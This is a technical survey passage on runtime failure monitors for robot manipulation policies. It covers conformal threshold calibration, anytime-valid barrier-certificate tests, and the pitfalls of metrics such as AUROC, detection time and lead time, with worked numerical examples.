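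Now the arm makes a twentieth successful run under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The run causes a false alarm only if that score ranks first, which has a 1/20 (5%) chance of happening. This argument works for any score, good or bad, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their scores. A gripper that wears out during the day would break this assumption, because later runs would tend to score higher.

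For $n$ calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the highest scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the largest score. With 99 runs, $k$ is 95, and the threshold is the fifth-largest score. If $k$ exceeds $n$, there are too few runs for the target. Ten runs, for example, are too few for a target below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%, but they had ten calibration runs for each of their two real tasks, which was enough only for the 10% target.

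### One calibration can be unlucky

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with 19 new runs. An engineer normally calibrates once and keeps that threshold, and its true false-alarm rate may be well above or below 5%.

Suppose 10% of all successful runs have a highest score above some value $v$. The false-alarm rate exceeds 10% only if the threshold is below $v$, which happens only if all 19 calibration runs stayed below $v$. If runs are independent and scores are continuous, so that no two runs tie, the chance of that is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. By the same calculation, the chance of exceeding the 5% target is $0.95^{19}$, or 38%.

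More calibration runs make a bad result less likely.

| Calibration successes | Threshold for a 5% target | Chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest score | 13.5% |
| 39 | 2nd largest | 8.8% |
| 99 | 5th largest | 2.5% |
| 999 | 50th largest | Less than one in a million |

These figures follow from a general result in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026): the share of successful runs that stay below the threshold has a Beta$(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance at the target rate as $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is therefore about 4.8 percentage points with 19 runs and 0.7 with 999. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples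 for most purposes. Collecting them would take about 17 hours at 60 successful runs an hour.

For smaller data sets, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee about the single calibration an engineer has. If the threshold is set at the largest score from 59 successful runs, the engineer can have 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The calculation is the same as for a test in which a monitor catches every failure. This guarantee requires a higher threshold, which will usually miss more failures.

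A small test is unlikely to reveal an unlucky calibration. The surgical-robot study used 20 further successful runs per task for testing. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would have a 12% chance of raising no alarms in all 20.

### A threshold that changes during the run

Many scores rise during a run even when it is going well, as the running sum in *SAFE* does. A constant threshold has to be higher than the scores normal runs reach near the end, so it is too high to catch many failures in the first few seconds.

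SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes with time, and FIPER offers one as an option. The engineers divide the calibration successes into two groups. From the first group they compute the average score $\mu(t)$ at each time $t$. For each run in the second group, they find the largest gap between its score $\eta_i(t)$ and that average:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{|\eta_i(t) - \mu(t)|}{s(t)}$$

The scale $s(t)$ can widen the margin when normal scores vary more. The engineers then choose a value $q$ high enough to cover the desired share of these gaps and set the threshold to $\mu(t) + q\,s(t)$.

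Suppose the average score is 1.0 after two seconds and 4.0 after eight, $s(t)$ is 1 throughout, and $q$ is 0.8. The threshold is then 1.8 at two seconds and 4.8 at eight. A run that scores 2.5 at two seconds triggers an alarm immediately, whereas with a constant threshold of 4.8 the alarm would not come until much later.

Each calibration run contributes one number, its worst score, so the 5% false-alarm target applies to the run as a whole. With a separate 95% threshold for each chunk, a successful run of 20 chunks would have 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If the chunks were independent, 64% of such runs would have at least one ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Neighbouring scores tend to move together, so the real figure is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

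Römer and colleagues tried three thresholds with FIPER. They used a strict constant threshold, a sensitive threshold set separately for each step, and the whole-run band. The table compares all three under the rule that both scores must cross their thresholds. Many of the test runs had altered scenes, so even the thresholds with a guarantee exceeded their targets.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
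|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Whole-run band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate threshold at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

FIPER's published 91% catch rate comes from the last row, the only one without a guarantee. Römer and colleagues consider the other two better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

A time-varying threshold also depends on the robot keeping to its usual pace. If the arm pauses for two seconds on the way to the shelf, the monitor compares its score at eight seconds with scores from a later stage of the task. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter how fast the robot works.

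### What the guarantee leaves open

Conformal calibration limits false alarms on successful runs from the same conditions as the calibration runs, but it does not limit missed failures. A monitor that gave every run a random score would also meet the 5% target, and it would catch about 5% of failures. Agia says that this calibration does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures or that it will avoid false alarms in successful runs under unfamiliar conditions. Those guarantees would require failure data or assumptions about the new conditions. Agia limits false alarms anyway, arguing that frequent false alarms make a system impractical to use.

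New conditions can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the engineers calibrated the monitor with clear glasses only, and it raises an alarm at every blue tumbler. If one successful run in five involves a tumbler and the false-alarm rate for clear glasses is still 5%, the overall rate is 24%. Calibrating on altered runs, as in *SAFECAST*, can reduce this problem.

Even under unchanged conditions, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over tasks and places. A robot that divides its time equally between ten rooms could average 5% with no false alarms in nine of them and a 50% rate in the tenth, where the afternoon sun shines into the camera. Calibrating each room separately solves this problem, but a 5% target then requires at least 190 successful runs across the ten rooms.

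Reusing calibration runs for other purposes can also weaken the guarantee. A monitor's scores tend to be too low on runs it was trained on, so a threshold set from those runs tends to be too low as well. Römer and colleagues note that their guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but they used one set for both training and calibration because this worked well in their experiments. SAFE calibrated its threshold on runs from the same set used to choose its settings.

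Another risk comes from unsafe successes. If the arm bumps someone's wrist in one of the 19 calibration runs and still delivers the glass, that run may well have the highest score. The threshold would then be set at the score of a collision, and the monitor would miss similar ones. Engineers should exclude such runs using a rule based on what happened, written before anyone looks at the scores. Removing runs because their scores are high would break the guarantee.

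If two detectors each have a 5% false-alarm limit and an alarm requires both scores to cross their thresholds, the combination also stays within 5%. If either score can trigger the alarm, the limit rises to 10%. Bringing it back to 5% means setting each score's limit at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 calibration runs. Sentinel's guarantee covers only STAC, and Agia makes no claim about the false-alarm rate of STAC and the vision-language model together.

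### From alarms per run to alarms per hour

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, a robot that makes 60 runs an hour, nearly all successful, will have about three false alarms an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. Only about one hour in 22 would pass without a false alarm ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). If the calibration was unlucky and the true rate is 10%, there will be about six an hour.

It is more useful to start from the number of false alarms an operator can accept. If that is one per shift of 480 runs, the limit is about 0.2% per run. A conformal threshold for that target needs at least 479 successful calibration runs. It would be higher than the threshold from 19 runs, so the monitor would miss more failures.

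The per-run rate also doesn't reflect the robot's speed. If the robot doubles its pace to 120 runs an hour and its scores stay the same, the operator gets six false alarms an hour instead of three.

### Tests that accumulate evidence

Conformal prediction needs past runs to set the threshold. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, describe a monitor that needs no calibration runs and tests whether a mathematical argument for the robot's safety still holds.

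The argument rests on a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state of the robot and its surroundings. Engineers first define a safe region, such as a box the arm must stay inside. The function must then meet three conditions:

- $B$ is never negative.
- $B$ is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
- From any state inside the region, the expected value of $B$ at the next step is no higher than its current value.

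If all three hold, the chance of ever leaving the region is at most the starting value of $B$. Suppose $B$ starts at 0.05. Its expected value can never rise above 0.05, but $B$ reaches at least 1 in every run that leaves the region. If more than 5% of runs left, the expected value would exceed 0.05.

In practice, a neural network learns $B$ from recorded runs, so the third condition may be false from the start, or may stop being true when the robot changes. The monitor tests this condition by betting against it. It starts each run with an evidence value $M_0 = 1$. Before each step it chooses a stake $\lambda_t$, and after the step it updates the evidence:

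$$M_{t+1} = M_t\left(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\right)$$

Suppose $B$ moves from 0.05 to 0.07, then to 0.06 and 0.09, and the stake is 10 each time. The evidence starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 in turn, which takes it to 1.2, 1.08 and 1.40. The monitor sets a larger stake when $B$ has recently been rising steadily and a stake of zero when $B$ has been falling. It also keeps the stake at or below $1/B$, so the evidence can never become negative.

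If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make the evidence grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of the evidence ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 10. The bound covers the whole run, so the false alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$ even if the monitor checks after every step, however long the run lasts. In a simulated system with a certificate known to be valid and $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raised alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any of 1,000 starting states.

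#### When the arm leaves too quickly

Cao and colleagues also tried the monitor in simulation with the VLA π0.5 on three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults. Some rotated the arm's commands, and one of these also ignored small movements. The rest pushed the arm's hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the simulated arm stopped and locked its brakes.

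The arm left the safe region in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. There were no alarms in 30 fault-free runs.

The remaining 19 cases show the main weakness of accumulating evidence, which is that it can be too slow. Most came from the drawer task with the stronger push and the bowl task with the two largest rotations. The arm left the region within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds at 20 steps a second, before enough evidence had accumulated.

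These results already come from a setting that favours early alarms, in which the threshold started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end of the run. Cao and colleagues compared three settings and give a formula for how much a lower starting threshold weakens the guarantee.

| Alarm threshold over the run | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the region despite the stop |
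|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 137 of 180 | 19 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 131 of 180 | 40 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 63 of 180 | 65 |

A false alarm here means an alarm raised while the certificate is valid, not one raised in a run that would have succeeded. With the weaker push, the arm never left the region, but the monitor raised alarms in 15 of 30 runs, and the stop reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10. Those alarms may be correct evidence that the certificate no longer holds, but they prevented no exits. An arm may also drift towards the edge without producing enough evidence against the certificate to trigger an alarm.

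The monitor also had information that a real robot often lacks. Its barrier function used 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the position of every object. A real robot would have to estimate many of these from camera images, and errors in the estimates could look like changes in $B$.

#### False alarms against delay

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off in change detection, where the aim is to notice quickly that a process has changed. In CUSUM, a method Ewan Page published in 1954, the monitor subtracts an allowance from each new score and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative. If the allowance is 0.5 and the score jumps from 0.3 to 1.0 when something goes wrong, the total grows by 0.5 a step and reaches an alarm level of 2 after four steps, or 4 after eight. Doubling the level roughly doubles the delay, but it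 typically makes false alarms far rarer.

Evidence that multiplies behaves in a similar way. If it starts at 1 and grows by 10% a step, it reaches 10, the alarm threshold for a 10% limit on false alarms, after 25 steps. It reaches 100, the threshold for a 1% limit, after 49 steps. If an arm leaves the region at step 35, the alarm would come in time under the 10% limit but not under the 1% limit.

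The false-alarm limit also applies to each run separately, because the evidence resets to 1 at the start of each one. To limit false alarms over many runs, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the allowed error among them. If the chance of any false alarm in a 480-run shift must stay below 5%, the limit for each run is about 0.01%, which raises the alarm level to 9,600. Evidence that grows 10% a step takes 97 steps, or almost five seconds, to reach that level.

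### When misses and false alarms differ in cost

A 5% target is a convention, and the right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The average cost per run is

$$C = p\,m\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,f\,c_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose 5% of runs fail, a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit (perhaps a minute of an operator's time), and a caught failure counts as no loss. The table gives the formula's result for each of FIPER's three thresholds, based on their catch and false-alarm rates.

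| | A miss costs 2 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | **0.10** | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Constant | 0.16 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| Whole-run band | 0.18 | **0.29** | 1.55 |
| Separate threshold at each step | 0.34 | 0.38 | **0.78** |

The threshold with the most false alarms is the best of the three when a missed failure would be very serious, but when a miss does little harm, the false alarms outweigh the monitor's benefit. Römer and colleagues make the same point, noting that an earlier warning may justify more false alarms in surgical assistance. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless, while a person has to check every alarm.

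Choosing a threshold with this formula requires data from failed runs, because the formula includes the miss rate. Setting a false-alarm limit does not require that data. The formula also needs separate figures for hazardous failures, which are far more serious than a stalled arm. Its assumption that a caught failure is harmless is optimistic, since some alarms come too late to help.

Engineers can ease the conflict by using two thresholds. The arm could slow down at the lower one, where a false alarm delays it by a few seconds, and stop only at the higher one. Each threshold needs its own false-alarm limit. Slowing down changes the rest of the run, so engineers have to calibrate the higher threshold on runs in which the arm slows down at the lower one.

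Engineers have to fix the threshold before the final test, because a threshold picked for its results on the test runs will look better than it is. Choosing among repeated calibrations has a similar effect. Suppose a team calibrates three times, with 19 new successes each time, and keeps the lowest of the three thresholds because it catches the most failures. The average false-alarm rate is then about 9%, although each calibration had a 5% target. Pooling the 57 runs and calibrating once would have kept the average below 5%.

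A safer procedure uses three separate sets of runs. Engineers first compare scores and threshold types on a development set that includes failures. They then set the threshold on new successful runs and record it with the exact versions of the policy and the monitor. After recording the threshold, they run the final test on failures and successes that nobody has used before. If they change the threshold because of the result, those runs become development data, and the new threshold needs another test.

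## Measuring detection and lead time

After setting the alarm threshold, engineers test the monitor on new runs to see which failures it catches and when its alarms arrive. Several common metrics give better scores to alarms that come early in the run, which is different from coming before the failure. An alarm at the first step of every run is as early as possible, but it doesn't help distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed.

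### Ranking runs and ranking steps

AUROC compares every positive example with every negative one. With $P$ positives, $N$ negatives and scores $s$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Papers usually compute it over whole runs, using each run's highest score. A monitor whose score jumps only at the last step of a failed run can then get a perfect AUROC. Huang and colleagues report 99.1 (on a 100-point scale) for ActProbe on unseen OpenVLA tasks when it could use the whole run, but 73.0 when it could use only the first quarter. The first-quarter figure gives no credit for late alarms, but it doesn't show whether anything had gone wrong by then.

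AUROC over single steps treats each step as an example, positive if the robot is failing at that moment, so it requires step-by-step labels. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected simulated runs frame by frame and marked where the robot first clearly deviated from its task and, if it later recovered, where it did so. On unseen tasks with the policy π0, ActProbe was slightly better than the MLP version of SAFE at identifying which runs would fail (69.5 vs. 67.7 over runs), but much worse at identifying when they were failing (55.4 vs. 76.6 over steps).

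Step-level AUROC can hide false alarms. A single high score in a successful 200-step run stops the robot, even if the other 199 steps have low scores. Long failures also carry more weight than short ones. A robot that stays stuck for 300 steps supplies as many positive examples as ten 30-step failures.

### When failures are rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If a share $p$ of runs fail, and the monitor has a true-positive rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$,

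$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 50 | 3% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but its alarms are less reliable when failures are rare. Almost all of them are right on a test set where half the runs fail, while nearly three in four are wrong in a workplace where 2% of runs fail.

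The area under the precision-recall curve combines precision with recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate. Going from the strictest threshold to the loosest, with precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ at threshold $k$, a common way to compute it is

$$\text{area} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

The area under the precision-recall curve is larger when a monitor gives its highest scores to real failures. A random score gets an area about equal to the failure rate. The three policies that Ma and colleagues tested failed in 19%, 39% and 46% of runs, so a random score would get about 0.19, 0.39 and 0.46. Areas from test sets with different failure rates are therefore not directly comparable.

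False alarms per hour, the number of false alarms divided by the robot's working hours, is easier to interpret. But a monitor that never raises an alarm scores perfectly on this measure, so the catch rate needs to be reported with it. The count also depends on how the software handles repeated alarms. If a score keeps crossing the threshold for ten seconds, one program may record ten alarms and another may merge them into one.

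### Early in the run

Detection time is the time of the first alarm, $t_i$, divided by the time limit $T$:

$$\text{DT}_i = \frac{t_i}{T}$$

Römer and colleagues divide the alarm time by the run's time limit and average the result over the failures a monitor catches, so a lower score means earlier detection. With a 20-second limit on the glass run, an alarm at 1.0 second scores 0.05 and one at 5.4 seconds, when the glass is sliding, scores 0.27. The alarm at 1.0 second gets the better score even though the gripper hasn't yet closed on the glass.

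Römer and colleagues point out that flagging every run at the first step gives a perfect detection time. In their tests, PCA-kmeans, which measures how far a scene lies from clusters of familiar scenes, came close to doing this on the chair-pushing task. Its detection time was 0.00, and its balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. The paper puts a method's detection time in brackets if the method flags fewer than 40% of failures or more than 60% of successes.

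Leaving missed failures out of the average detection time can also make a monitor look faster than it is. Suppose a monitor catches three failures, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of the time limit, so the average is 0.5. Engineers then raise the threshold, which moves the alarm at 0.2 to 0.3 and eliminates the other two. The average falls to 0.3, although every alarm is now later or missing.

Time-weighted accuracy (TWA), which Römer and colleagues introduced under the name "timestep-wise accuracy", corrects for this by giving missed failures no credit. With $N_f$ failed runs and a false-alarm rate $f$,

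$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}(1-\text{DT}_i) + (1-f)\right]$$

A monitor that flags every run at the first step gets a TWA of 0.50. But early guesses can still score higher than well-timed alarms. Suppose that in every failed run the trouble starts at 0.8 of the time limit. A monitor that raises the alarm exactly then, and never in a successful run, gets (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.60. Another monitor bases its alarms only on how difficult the starting scene looks. It flags 90% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones at the first step, and gets (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65.

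The rope-folding test by Römer and colleagues had a similar result. PCA-kmeans had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and an average detection time of 0.01, which gave it a TWA of 0.64. Their novelty score, RND, had a higher balanced accuracy (0.72), but its average detection time was 0.44 and its TWA was 0.55.

Huang and colleagues vary the threshold and plot accuracy against the average time of the first alarm. They measure accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall:

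$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts caught failures, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed failures. An engineer can use the curve to choose a monitor by setting a maximum delay and false-alarm rate and looking for the highest F1 within those limits. The curve is summarised in one number by the area it dominates, measured from the worst corner, where F1 is 0 and the alarm comes at the end. ActProbe's area was 12.7% larger on average than those of earlier methods. But if half the test runs fail, a monitor that flags every run at the first step, without distinguishing failures from successes, gets an F1 of 0.67 at time zero, and so an area of 0.67 out of 1.

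Seligmann and colleagues designed a metric, AUCPDT, that avoids this problem. Its starting point is the penalised detection time (PDT), which equals the detection time for a caught failure and 1 for a missed one, averaged over all failed runs. They compute precision and PDT at each threshold, drop thresholds that another threshold beats on both, and sort the rest by rising precision:

$$\text{AUCPDT} = \sum_{k=2}^{K}(P_k - P_{k-1})\,\text{PDT}_k$$

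Suppose half the runs fail. Flagging every run immediately gives a precision of 0.5 and a PDT of 0. A stricter threshold gives a precision of 0.8 and a PDT of 0.4, and the strictest gives 1.0 and 0.7. The AUCPDT is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.26, and lower is better. The sum starts at a precision of 0.5, so flagging every run does not improve the score.

The metric shows differences that the precision-recall area misses. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, STAC ranked the runs better, with an area of 1.00 against 0.94 for VLA-FAIL, but VLA-FAIL gave its alarms earlier, with an AUCPDT of 0.18 against 0.31 for STAC. AUCPDTs are comparable only when they come from the same runs, because the worst possible value is 1 minus the failure rate. A useless monitor gets 0.20 when 80% of runs fail and 0.80 when 20% do.

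The next table shows what a program would get for flagging every run at the first step, if half the runs fail.

| Metric | Result | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC over runs | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.50 | 1 |
| Mean detection time | 0 | 0 |
| TWA | 0.50 | 1 |
| Area under the F1 and time curve | 0.67 | 1 |
| AUCPDT | 0.50 (the worst possible) | 0 |

None of these calculations uses the time when the run went wrong. If the glass hits the person's foot at 6.9 seconds and the alarm comes at 8.0, the alarm is 1.1 seconds after the impact. The detection time is still a fairly good 0.40, because the alarm comes 12 seconds before the time limit.

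### Before the failure

Lead time, by contrast, depends on a specified later event. For run $i$ it is

$$L_i = t_i^{\text{event}} - t_i^{\text{delivered}}$$

A negative value means that the alarm came after the event.

Lead time to onset can be measured only if the onset is fixed independently of the monitor. If annotators place the onset where the monitor's score jumps, every monitor will appear to warn at about the right moment. But independent rules also define the onset differently. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) uses a vision-language model to find the earliest visible failure, such as a missed grasp. *ProTracer* (2026) excludes mistakes that the robot later corrects. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* marks an irreversible mistake.

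Suppose a robot's gripper closes on air at 1.0 second, then tries again and grips the glass too high at 2.0 seconds. The glass starts to slide at 5.0 seconds, and after 5.8 seconds the robot can no longer prevent the failure by setting it down. The table gives a plausible interpretation of each rule for this example.

| Rule | Onset | Lead time of an alarm at 4.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-RECOVER*: earliest failure to grasp or place the object, or contact that spoils the plan | 1.0 s | −3.0 s |
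| *ProTracer*: earliest deviation after which the run never returns to a successful course | 2.0 s | −2.0 s |
| *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*: earliest irreversible mistake, or clearly unrecoverable behaviour | 5.8 s | +1.8 s |

The *Hide-and-Seek* instructions also require the language model to name a frame even when it finds no decisive change, and to mark its confidence as low in those cases. Anyone using such labels to measure lead time should check those cases by hand.

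Seligmann and colleagues argue against relying on an onset because labelling it takes a lot of work and the choice is arbitrary when a robot may retry. The table supports the second point. Their metric is a reasonable way to rank monitors on the same runs, but it can't replace a lead time when someone needs to know whether a warning came before the glass slipped. In that case, it is better to state the rule used to label the onset and show how the result changes under another rule, or to use a physical event such as the impact.

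Li and colleagues claim no lead time for the monitors they studied. They had no human labels for when failures began. They considered using the loss of a grasp as a sign of onset, but in 14 successful runs the robot lost its grasp before it first succeeded.

Measuring lead time also requires a log of when the robot or operator received the alarm. In the humanoid robot test by Huang and colleagues, the detectors ran on recordings after the attempts were over. This is a fair way to compare scores, but the alarm time is then the time of the data that triggered the alarm, which leaves out any delay from computing or sending it.

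Lead times also have to be calculated run by run. Ma and colleagues compare the average alarm time with the average onset, which isn't enough to establish their conclusion that the alarms come early enough for timely intervention. Suppose two runs go wrong at 0.2 and 0.8 of the time limit, and their alarms come at 0.5 and 0.4. The average alarm (0.45) comes before the average onset (0.50), but the first alarm is late, and the second is so early that it may have nothing to do with the failure.

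Such coincidences can account for many apparent warnings. If a monitor raises false alarms in 30% of successful runs during the first five seconds, it will also do so in about 30% of failing runs that look normal until then. If it raises an alarm in the first five seconds of 40% of runs where failure begins at five seconds, only the extra 10 percentage points or so are evidence that its alarms predict failure. Schneider and colleagues compared the timing of several monitors' signals with the annotated failure step. Some signals came well before or after that step, and they think these may reflect deviations less directly related to the failure.

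A useful summary is the share of all $N_f$ failures with a lead time of at least $\ell$ seconds:

$$G(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of failures with } L_i \geq \ell}{N_f}$$

$G(0.5)$ is the fraction of all failures, including missed ones, for which the monitor raises an alarm at least half a second before the harm. If it does so for 20 of 40 failures, $G(0.5)$ is 0.50.

Shangguan and colleagues measure alarms against the last moment at which an emergency stop would still save the object on the plate, $t_{\text{stop}}$. They count an alarm after that moment as a false positive, even if the object did fall. For correct alarms, they report a timeliness ratio:

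$$\eta = \frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{t_{\text{stop}}}$$

The best ratio is 1, because alarms that come earlier than necessary slow the robot's work. In simulation, several versions of FAIL-Detect flagged every run, so they caught every failure, but their precision was only 0.37–0.39 and their ratios were 0.08–0.27. They would still have ranked above PREFAIL on mean detection time, although PREFAIL had a precision and recall of 0.995 and a ratio of 0.92. But a ratio of 1 leaves no time to deliver the alarm. If the last useful moment is 0.6 seconds into the run, even a ratio of 0.92 leaves only 48 milliseconds.

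### A near-perfect AUROC with frequent warnings

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested whether OpenVLA's internal activations reveal an approaching failure. The experiments altered the images the policy received but left the simulated scene unchanged. Each condition had 100 runs, 20 on each of five LIBERO-10 tasks. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

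In each failed run, a program set the failure time at the first sign that the robot had taken the wrong object, dropped its object or stopped making progress. If it found no such sign, it used the time limit. Steps no more than 15 before the failure time counted as positive. A logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability, then scored every step. A simpler comparison method scored activations by their position along the line from the average successful run to the average failed one. The results below are for steps in failed runs with the black rectangle.

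| Monitor | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, layer 8 | 0.952 | 0.229 |
| Logistic probe, layer 10 | 0.801 | 0.092 |
| Logistic probe, layer 16 | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Difference of averages, layer 16 | 0.654 | 0.057 |

A score based on disagreement between sampled actions reached an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

The best probe's AUROC is much higher than its area under the precision-recall curve because positive steps are rare. They probably make up about 3% of steps, since a weak monitor with an AUROC of 0.585 had an area of only 0.035. If 30 of 1,000 steps are positive, a threshold that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 4% of the other 970 produces 39 false positives, so only 38% of the flagged steps are positive. Most flagged steps can therefore be wrong even though the probe's area of 0.352 is about ten times the chance level.

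Mahato and Ren then applied the layer-16 probe, without retraining, to runs in which the camera image was jittered. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 and its area to 0.062. In another condition, they changed the image's colours, and none of the 100 runs failed. With no positive steps, neither figure can be calculated, so this condition can't show whether the probe detects failures. The result is also odd, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images. Someone should check the set-up before drawing conclusions from it.

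The probe also warned often, producing 3.32 warnings per clean run with the threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores from clean runs. At 60 runs an hour, that would be about 199 warnings an hour, even though warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps. A few of these warnings may have been correct, because "clean" refers to the images and some clean runs fail. The high count is also partly due to the threshold, which about 5% of clean steps exceed by design, and each run has hundreds of steps. A threshold based on each run's highest score would give fewer warnings and catch fewer failures.

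Mahato and Ren claim only "retrospective separability rather than prediction on independent episodes". The training and test runs shared tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe may partly be recognising runs like those it was trained on. They trained it with a 20-step window and tested it with a 15-step one. Nobody checked the failure times by hand, and a timeout may come long after recovery became impossible. The logger also deleted warning signs from runs that later succeeded, so the labels depend on how each run ended. They document no rule for choosing the three layers and give no confidence intervals.

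Their appendix has a good example of a misleading lead time. In these runs the robot executed a dummy action during each warning, which changed the AUROCs. The layer-16 probe had an AUROC of 0.815 and an average lead time of 182 steps. The difference of averages at layer 10 had an AUROC of only 0.572, but its average lead time was 430 steps. The weaker monitor probably has the longer lead time because warnings scattered through a run tend to start early, and the measured failure often comes at the end.

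### The figures a report needs

AUROC, TWA and AUCPDT are useful for comparing monitors on the same runs. To judge one monitor for one job, a reader needs at least the following:

- The number of failed and successful test runs, how the failures arose, and the failure rate expected in use.
- The failures caught and the successes interrupted at one threshold fixed before the test, given as counts (such as 32 of 40 and 6 of 60), with hazardous failures listed separately.
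- The false alarms per hour at the planned pace of work, the rule for merging repeated alarms, and the precision at the expected failure rate.
- The event used to measure lead time, who or what fixed its time, and the share of all failures in which the alarm arrived at least a stated number of seconds before it.
- The same figures for a program that raises an alarm at the first step of every run.

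## Checking whether a score reflects evidence or elapsed time

It is useful to compare a monitor with a program that raises an alarm at the first step of every run, and with one that raises an alarm only after a run has lasted a set time. In many tests, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing run continues until the time limit. The second program can then separate failures from successes using only a clock, with no camera or other sensor, because a run that is still going after a while will probably fail.

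### A clock that catches every failure

Li and colleagues studied this problem in *EgoOddball*, their audit of published monitors. In one example, from real runs in which a robot pushes a chair under a table, a successful run ended at step 16 and a failed run at step 48. The clock's score was the number of steps so far. They set its threshold from ten earlier successes, using Sentinel's method, and got 22.2 steps, a length that about 95% of successful runs should stay under. The software checked for alarms every four steps, so the alarm came at step 24. The successful run had already ended, so it counted as a success with no false alarm. The failed run was still going, so it counted as a failure detected halfway through.

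Over all 20 test runs, the clock caught all ten failures and raised two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. STAC, Sentinel's action-consistency score, reached 0.75–0.85 depending on the variant. GPT-4o, which judged the runs from images, reached 0.95. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

A monitor can benefit from longer failures even if it doesn't count steps, because an alarm at any step counts and a longer run offers more chances for one. Suppose a monitor produces a random number at each step, with a 2% chance of passing the threshold. It will raise an alarm in 28% of 16-step successes and 62% of 48-step failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Doubling the time limit to 96 steps raises the balanced accuracy to 0.79, though the numbers are still random. AUROC has the same problem when it is calculated from each run's highest score. The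 highest of 48 random numbers exceeds the highest of 16 three times out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75. Running totals usually benefit even more from longer failures.

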